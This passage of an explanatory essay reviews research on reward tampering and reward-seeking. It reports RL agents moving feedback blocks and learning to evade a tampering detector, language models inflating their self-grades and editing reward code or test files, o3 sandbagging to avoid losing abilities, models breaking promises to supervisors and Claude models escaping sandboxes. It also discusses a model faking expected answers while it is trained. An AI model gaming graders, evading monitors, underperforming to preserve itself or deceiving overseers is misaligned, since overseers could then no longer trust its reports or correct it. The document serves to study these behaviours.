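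An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of only 1.0 from apples. It went straight to the blocks and carried them to new places. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that received its reward directly rather than through the blocks. It earned 14.8 and still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the register working, and they recommend comparing agents with a baseline of this kind.

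The rate of tampering was also high because the blocks stood in the room where the agent worked, so an agent exploring at random would soon bump into them. In the two-action calculation, this corresponds to a high starting probability of tampering. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be less likely when the task gives the agent no reason to touch the equipment that delivers its feedback.

Uesato and colleagues' remedy, decoupled approval, has two parts. First, a supervisor scores how good each action is overall, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent maximises only the score for its next action. Second, the policy draws two actions independently at each step. It carries out one of them, *a*, and asks the supervisor about the other, *k*. The update uses only the answer about *k*:

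θ ← θ + α *d̃* ∇θ log πθ(*k*|*s*)

Here α is the step size and *d̃* is the supervisor's score for *k* as it appears in the register, after any tampering.

Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for doing the task and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever the register shows. An agent that asks about the action it carries out sees 1 for the task and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers with probability *p* sees an average of 1 + 10*p* when it asks about the task and 10*p* when it asks about tampering. Tampering raises both averages equally, so the task's average is 1 higher whatever *p* is.

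| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Reward out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

Even without decoupling, approval removed most of the tampering. Those agents gathered apples as intended until their route took them next to a block, which they then picked up. Because they valued only the next action, they didn't seek out chances to tamper.

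The proof behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the supervisor's answer whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering replaced every answer with a constant, the agent would learn nothing from the answers. The experiments also used an unusually good supervisor, a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards.

The detector in the table was a second network that recognised tampering. It caught every episode with tampering by an agent it hadn't encountered before. The researchers then trained an agent with a penalty whenever the detector registered possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector's estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. This agent learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

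That result is better evidence about objectives than the 78%, because the agent found another route to the same large number after the first was closed. But it found the new route through further training, so the result shows what the training algorithm was selecting for. It doesn't show whether a finished policy with fixed weights would have looked for a second route by itself.

### Models that grade their own work

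In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave a language model direct control over its reward by using the grade it gave itself as the reward. They model this as a decision process with hidden states, which include the true quality of an answer, and observations, from which the reward program computes a reward between 0 and 1. Task actions affect the observations only by changing the state, while a wireheading action, *a*_w, affects them directly.

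Their lemma makes three assumptions. The wireheading action always yields an expected reward of 1, task actions yield at most *r*_task, which is less than 1, and the wireheading action is available in every state. An agent that always wireheads then earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that starts with a task action earns at most *r*_task on that step and at most 1 on each later step, for a total of no more than *r*_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − *r*_task. If honest work earns at most 0.8, each step of honest work costs the agent at least 0.2, however much or little it values the future.

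If honest work could also earn 1, the lemma would no longer apply and the two actions could earn the same reward, as the parcel robot's policies do under a cap of 40. The lemma also covers only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. In this experiment, finding it was easy because the model already had to write a grade after every answer and only had to write higher ones.

Africa and Ting trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. In the first condition, an external measure set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself but the external measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the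 same prompts, so any difference between them came from whether the grade set the reward.

When Llama's grade of its own summaries was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When external grading set the reward, reward and accuracy both stayed near 0.20. Llama's average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. The remaining 0.55 may not all be overconfidence, because the external measure was ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, and a sound summary in different words can score low.

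Accuracy was low because once the grade was the reward, the reward did not depend on the answer, so training did not favour better answers. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, and on film reviews the inflation was only about 0.20.

Africa and Ting call this wireheading, but neither model had to tamper with any equipment, because the experimenters had already let it grade itself. A fixed habit of writing high grades explains the results as well as a desire for reward does. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would have to disconnect the grade from the reward after training and check whether the model looked for another way to raise its score. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't set the reward, for instance to influence whether its developers release it.

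### Editing the reward program

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment, is the best-known test of whether a language model will rewrite its own reward program. Turner writes in *2025 era reward hacking* that the researchers tried to nudge a Claude model gradually towards modifying its reward function. Turner counts 8 trials out of 33,000 in which the model did so, about 0.02%, even though the function was clearly broken. Even if a broader definition of tampering multiplied that count several times, the rate would still be well below 1%.

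Turner takes this as support for the prediction that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly optimise their reward signal. The result is good evidence that this model had no strong, general desire for a high output from the program, since such a desire would have shown up far more often. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if training continued with the program exposed, because further training can amplify even a rate this low. In the two-action calculation, where tampering earns a reward of 10 and the task earns 1, a policy that starts out tampering in 8 of 33,000 runs is tampering in half of its runs after about 4,600 steps.

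### What reward hacking is evidence of

Reports of language models "hacking" their rewards have become common, but Turner disagrees with the many readers who have taken them as proof that his 2022 essay was wrong. He argues that "reward hacking" has covered two things since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the term in 2016. In one, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or searching for whatever input its particular reward model scores highest. In the other, it finds an unintended solution, such as a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. Turner considers what people have observed "basically pure specification gaming", so it isn't evidence for the first kind of system.

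People use the term "reward hacking" loosely, as a case from October 2026 shows. The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, not to output code it had memorised. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model repeatedly output memorised code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as a form of reward hacking, but the model was taking a test after its training, and it broke a rule to get the expected answer without changing the scoring.

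Turner's generalisation has exceptions. For example, METR reports models that manipulated a timer, and *From Rebound to Remedy* describes one that replaced its own tests. These cases show that tampering happens, but not what objectives the models had.

Suppose a policy's goal is a high number in its reward register, but it can affect that number only by submitting code. If the tests are incomplete, it will write code that satisfies the tests and nothing else. A policy whose goal is just to pass the tests will do the same. Gaming is therefore evidence that a model's goal isn't what its users wanted, since a model whose goal was working software wouldn't submit a list of memorised answers when it could have written the program. But gaming doesn't distinguish between the remaining goals, such as passing the tests and raising the number in the register.

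Turner is right that one can't infer a desire for reward from gaming, but one can't infer the absence of that desire either. Turner's conclusion that language models apparently aren't trying to maximise their reward signals therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the Anthropic experiment. Reward optimisation includes choosing ordinary actions because they earn reward, and Turner concedes that there is no experimental data on this kind and no known way to test reliably for it.

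A model's written reasoning doesn't establish whether it wants reward for its own sake. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that some action will get a higher reward: it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating the AIs it has read about, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking reward for its own sake.

### Reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI found that a model's talk of reward increased during reinforcement learning. If this talk were only a manner of speaking picked up from text, one might expect it to stay roughly constant. The researchers examined part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given.

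Over that stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no tasks of that kind. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in tests of both alignment and engineering ability. The model also reasoned explicitly about "reward" more often, and it more often searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. Metagaming also rose in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change.

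This is the best reply to Turner so far, because it shows training strengthening thoughts about reward in a model that could already have them. It fits Meinke's model, in which reasoning about reward spreads because it helps with many tasks. But it doesn't show that the model wanted reward. The model's rate of misaligned actions hardly changed overall during this training, and it used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In one run it reasoned about maximising the "final reward" of a conversation, but OpenAI also found that it couldn't directly interpret the model's reasons for its misaligned actions from what the model wrote.

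Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% by the time OpenAI released the model. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down its old reasons.

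Learning to exploit graders might also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, linked reward hacking in training to broader misalignment. OpenAI ran some of that study's tests on its own model and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI's model had learned to think about graders but very rarely succeeded in cheating them in the training that OpenAI examined.

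Low rates of misconduct are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Choosing between respecting the sandbox's boundary and completing the task is similar to choosing whether to tamper with reward, though the two behaviours aren't the same.

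The large decline shows how much such rates can differ between successive models from one developer. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the models behaving better when they think they are being checked.

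### Reasoning about the next set of weights

Wanting reward can mean wanting to be kept as the next policy. A high score usually serves this goal, but in one of OpenAI's tests it works against it. The model learns that if it scores above a threshold, its developers will remove some of its abilities and won't deploy it. A model that only wanted a high score would answer as well as it could, while one that wanted to stay as it was would try to score below the threshold.

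The model held back in 1.7% of runs before its safety training and in 10.8% by the time of its release. OpenAI judges that the released model acted at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or its abilities. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, the model's talk of being evaluated no longer rose significantly during the earlier training. These results suggest that o3 sometimes took its own future into account. They don't establish its objective, since a model might also hold back because it predicted that the hidden grader would reward caution.

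More direct evidence comes from models that reason about their own training. The LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later versions, and in some cases describe those versions as their future selves.

Even written reasoning of this kind would be hard to interpret. For example, a model in training might believe one answer is right but think its trainers expect another. It might then reason that giving the expected answer will prevent training from removing its honesty, and give that answer.

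A policy whose objective was reward would also give the expected answer, so the answer reveals little about the policy's objective. The written reasoning is more informative, but a model can write about a consequence without acting on it. The LessWrong essay distinguishes knowing about a consequence from letting that knowledge affect a choice.

The plan also seems unlikely to work. Suppose the expected answer earns 1, the honest answer earns 0, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.5. Giving the honest answer then scores −0.5, which makes honest answers less likely. Giving the expected answer scores 0.5, which makes expected answers more likely and so also reduces the probability of honest ones. Turner's raspberry-collecting agent avoided the blueberry because it predicted that a reward would strengthen whatever had earned it.

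The plan could succeed only if training also reinforced the reasoning before the answer, including the intention to stay honest when it mattered. This is possible because a language model's reasoning is part of the output that training makes more or less likely. The resulting model would give its trainers the answers they expected while privately planning to answer differently elsewhere, and it would earn the same rewards as a model that had learned only to give the expected answers.

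## Tests that tell apart policies with the same reward

If several policies earn the same reward in training, an engineer can tell them apart by changing one fact that affects their objectives differently and seeing which policies behave differently. For the parcel robot, this meant moving the register or swapping a chip. With a real network, nobody knows the objective in advance, so the engineer has to work back from the change in behaviour to the objectives that could explain it.

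### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin, worth a reward of 10, was always at the right-hand end beside a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the network still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

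The success rate alone could have hidden this, because a player can run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any attempt to get the coin.

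Moving the coin ruled out one objective but left others possible. The agent might have been running towards the wall, for example, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Training also used a separate network, called a critic, to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

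Other tests separated other pairs of goals. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it was following colour more than shape. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which were shown in the corner of the screen.

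A policy can also fail after a change because it no longer acts competently, which reveals nothing about its goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrated the difference on a small grid by comparing two explanations of a policy's path, one in which it was heading for some square and one in which it was following a rule with no goal. When a policy went efficiently to where the goal used to be, the probability that it was heading for some square was over 99.9%. When a policy had memorised one route and got lost after its starting point moved, that probability was about 7%. Similarly, the CoinRun network kept dodging obstacles skilfully, which is evidence that it hadn't simply broken down.

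Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. In both cases, going right no longer always earned the reward, so the reward distinguished that policy from getting the coin. The original ambiguity resembles the one in inverse reinforcement learning, except that here the training algorithm resolves it, and may do so differently than its designers would.

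This remedy doesn't work as well against a policy that pursues reward. The designers reward the agent for reaching the coin wherever they put it, so a policy that pursues reward and predicts it correctly will go to the coin too. Varied training can penalise such a policy only when it mispredicts what earns reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change the model's beliefs instead of its training tasks. Their study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related risks. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's beliefs about what its grader prefers causally affect its behaviour. A grader here is anything that scores or checks the model's work, including a monitor after training has ended. For an automatic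 grader, "prefers" means "gives a higher score to".

A model can meet this definition without writing anything about reward. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of runs, but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. A policy that has learned to write good code and has no beliefs about graders is not a reward-seeker, even if it earns a high reward.

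The simplest experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one test, a user asks for an odd number while data attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late version of o3 ignored the user to satisfy the grader. But models can recognise such a conflict as a test. In one run, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. A reward-seeker can therefore pass this kind of test by guessing its purpose.

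Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by training the belief into the model. They write a description of a fictional world, have a language model extract facts from it, and generate about 4,600 articles, memos, forum threads and other documents that treat those facts as true. They then train the model to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never how AI models respond, because the model might simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

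The first preferences concern coding style. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop. They can put text in single or double quotes, and handle errors or let the program stop. None of these options is generally correct, so a model has little reason to favour one apart from habit and what it believes others want.

### Why one belief is not enough

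A model that learns its grader prefers comprehensions may start writing more of them to get a higher score, or because it has concluded that users probably like them too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer, and it confounded their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach it that a fictional European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and switched to comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the experiment couldn't identify which one it was trying to please.

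The solution is to teach the model that two authorities have conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The test can also replace users with OpenAI's leadership, which represents the developer, or with European law, which serves as a control because it is unlikely to influence a coding model's choices.

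Let *f* be a feature such as using comprehensions and ¬*f* its opposite. *G* is the grader and *D* the other authority. *R*(*G*_f, *D*_¬f) is how often the model shows the feature when it believes that the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the opposite. The measure is

Δ_f = logit *R*(*G*_f, *D*_¬f) − logit *R*(*G*_¬f, *D*_f)

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, but so does one that doesn't recall the documents while it is working.

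Odds are useful here because percentages can't exceed 100. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while the smaller rise from 90% to 98% multiplies them by more than 5. To avoid infinite values, Højmark and colleagues add one imaginary run with the feature and one without it. If all 300 runs show the feature, the rate counts as 301/302 and its logit is 5.7.

### Models with known targets

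The researchers tested the method on models whose targets they had chosen. Starting from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, they trained one version to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. For the grader-pleasing version, reversing the preferences of the grader and the users changed how often it used comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

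The method did less well with the user-pleasing version, whose average gap leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four groups of tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its target least reliably. Its gaps had also moved towards users compared with the original model. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the method more convincing as a measure of change than as a test of which authority a model ranks first.

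Teaching the beliefs can also change the preferences under study. The three versions acted for their targets in 67–72% of held-out scenarios before the document training, and in 37–46% afterwards. They still favoured the intended target about three times as often as either rival, but an engineer using this method is measuring a somewhat different model from the original.

Chance variation between training runs seems small by comparison. When the researchers repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the recipe, the rate of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so entirely new documents might have produced more variation.

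### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding features and two directions, and tested them on 14 groups of coding tasks.

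On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opposing authorities, and the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 for each. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model hadn't just become more responsive to whatever it read. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.171.

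A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. To finish a task, the model needs an editing tool, and to get permission to use any tools, it must promise a supervisor never to use that one. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition:

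| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the change in log-odds is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2, so reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68. For the early checkpoint, the change is −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75, so the odds about doubled.

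The 87% was close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the copy that learned honesty would be rewarded. That copy kept its promise even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Someone who tested only that copy could have mistaken it for an honest model. In a second test, the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small early in training and large later.

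### Models trained to cheat

The team also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b for passing tests without supervising how it passed them, and the model learned to edit the test files. The grader's effect on the rate of comprehensions, averaged over the three authorities that opposed the grader, was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, which Redwood trained in the same way, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi seemed to learn reward-seeking more slowly.

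The documents didn't mention test files or any other exploit. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model responded to its grader's preference for comprehensions. The result is therefore evidence that cheating had generalised into a broader tendency to satisfy the grader, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

After the document training, the model edited the test file in only 2% of runs on a separate cheating test, no more often than the original model. But it passed an impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original, by writing code that returned the required wrong answer for that one input. In the terms used for the parcel robot, it was mostly gaming the reward program rather than replacing it, so the earlier result doesn't show that the model's objective was to control that program.

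### How far the measurements reach

One alternative explanation is that the late o3 checkpoint was simply better at using what it had read. On ten of the groups of tasks, among the runs with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' claims in their reasoning rose from roughly 1% to 11%. When the researchers counted only runs that recalled the preferences correctly, the increase in the grader's influence remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 on average. But this filter left very few early runs, at most 1.1% on each of those ten groups, so the result makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

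The documents could also favour one authority, for instance if a grader that cares about quotation marks is more believable than a chief executive who does. Højmark and colleagues matched the length and number of the documents but couldn't rule this out. They argue that such a bias can't explain a change between checkpoints that read the same documents, which holds if both checkpoints find the documents about equally believable. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic for every authority, which is weak evidence that believability didn't shift in the grader's favour.

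The results come from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from o3 checkpoints without safety training, so they don't establish how the released o3 would behave. A gap near zero on another model would be hard to interpret, because the team had to adjust its documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

The method also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Both change their behaviour when they learn that the grader prefers something different. The late checkpoint's 87% and 9% are therefore consistent with either wanting reward or wanting to be kept as the next policy.

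### Looking for the grader inside the network

Researchers can also search a network's internal activity for a representation of the grader and then change that representation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same underlying model, describes such experiments on a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

One tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's internal activity at one point in a text into a written description. Anthropic sampled 50 points from each coding transcript and looked for descriptions that mentioned grading. Most of these indicated only that the model believed a grader existed, but some indicated that it was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. The second kind occurred almost exclusively in tasks that Anthropic had classed as high risk for grader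 exploitation, and both kinds became more common in those tasks during training. The model rarely wrote any of this in its visible reasoning.

These descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic compared them with linear probes, which measure how closely the network's activity matches a chosen pattern. To find a pattern for grading, the researchers recorded the activity produced by a phrase about an assistant writing code and subtracted it from the activity produced by a similar phrase that also mentioned training and grading. The probes gave higher readings on the transcripts where the autoencoder had found awareness of a grader, so the two methods broadly agreed.

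A probe shows only that the network contains some information. Anthropic tested whether the model used it by steering, which here meant suppressing the grading pattern while the model worked. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. That reward fell most when Anthropic suppressed the pattern most specific to exploiting an AI judge.

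This is better evidence than a probe reading because the researchers changed the representation and the model's behaviour changed as a result. The effects were mainly on presentation. The content of the model's solutions and its approach to the problem mostly stayed the same, though the researchers didn't systematically measure effects beyond presentation. The experiment supports the claim that a representation of the grader influenced how the model presented its work, but it doesn't support the claim that winning the grader's approval was the model's main objective.

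Another test compared training with Anthropic's internal use of the model, where transcripts showed little awareness of a grader. When the researchers made training prompts look more like ordinary requests, the same habits of presentation became less common and reward fell, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly. The training prompts must also have encouraged those habits in some way other than by making the model aware of a grader.

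### Reward without the task

Turner's definition of a reward optimiser leads to a more direct test, in which the system chooses between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. Turner predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably chooses the reward. To disprove this, a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication would have to show a system choosing the reward more than 70% of the time and also trying to influence the reward signal.

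The late o3 checkpoint's 87% is above 70%, but it doesn't meet these criteria. When the model broke its promise, it was completing the task, so the same action served both the task and the reward. The other condition comes closer, since the model kept its promise in 91% of runs and gave up a task that it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted done, but an honest model would have done the same. The model didn't try to alter its score in either condition, and it deceived the supervisor rather than the grader.

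The study shows that Turner's prediction leaves out a large class of reward-seekers. A model could base every choice on what its grader prefers but never try to interfere with the signal, so it would not meet Turner's last condition. Turner's prediction could therefore hold even if reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense became common.

Turner's second prediction is about what would cause a model to optimise for reward. If someone did find such a model, it might only be imitating the reward-seeking AIs described in its training data. Turner predicts that the finding would fail all three of these checks: repeating it with a model that was never trained on text about AI, using a reliable method to remove the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AIs and seeing whether the behaviour remains, and showing by credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour.

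Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that gives a model Turner's choice. Developers put the model in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it that it controls its own weights and training process there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward on the current episode should do so even if it realises that the developers won't release it afterwards. A model that wants influence over how the AI behaves later has a reason to refuse. In principle, an honest test could distinguish wanting reward from wanting to be kept, which the document method can't do.

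The model has to believe the offer, however. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it tries to take the reward, then train it not to do so. Developers could build a reputation for honesty, but if they train models on the results of these tests, a reward-seeker may learn not to trust them.

### From the grader to the register

The parcel robot's five objectives have counterparts for a coding model, the first of which is code that does what its user wants. Suppose the model can affect its reward only through the code it submits, and that it learns that its grader and its users prefer different styles:

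| Objective | Style the model should choose |
|---|---|
| Code that does what the user wants | The user's |
| Data that make the work look good | Depends on whose standard the model applies |
| A high output from the grading program | The grader's |
| A high number in the register | The grader's |
| A misfiring transistor | Neither, unless the style affects the transistor |

The document experiments can therefore distinguish between a model that follows its grader and one that follows its user. They can't distinguish between a model whose goal is a high output from the grading program and one whose goal is a high number in the register, because nothing in the documents suggests that the output and the number could differ. The grading pattern that Anthropic suppressed doesn't distinguish them either, because the phrases used to find it mention grading and judges but not where a score is stored.

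The same formula could compare the two if the documents described a fault between the program and the register. One copy of a model might learn that single quotes raise the program's output but that, because of the fault, double quotes leave a higher number in the register. Another copy would learn the reverse. In the formula, the program would replace the grader and the register would replace the other authority. A positive gap would then suggest that the model's objective is a high output from the program, and a negative gap would suggest that it is a high number in the register.

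Researchers would first need to try this on models they had trained to prefer one or the other, because a gap of zero could mean either that the model had no preference or that the documents hadn't worked. They would also find it hard to tell whether a preference existed before the experiment. A model whose objective had only ever been "a high score" might never have distinguished the program's output from the stored number, and the documents themselves could create the preference.
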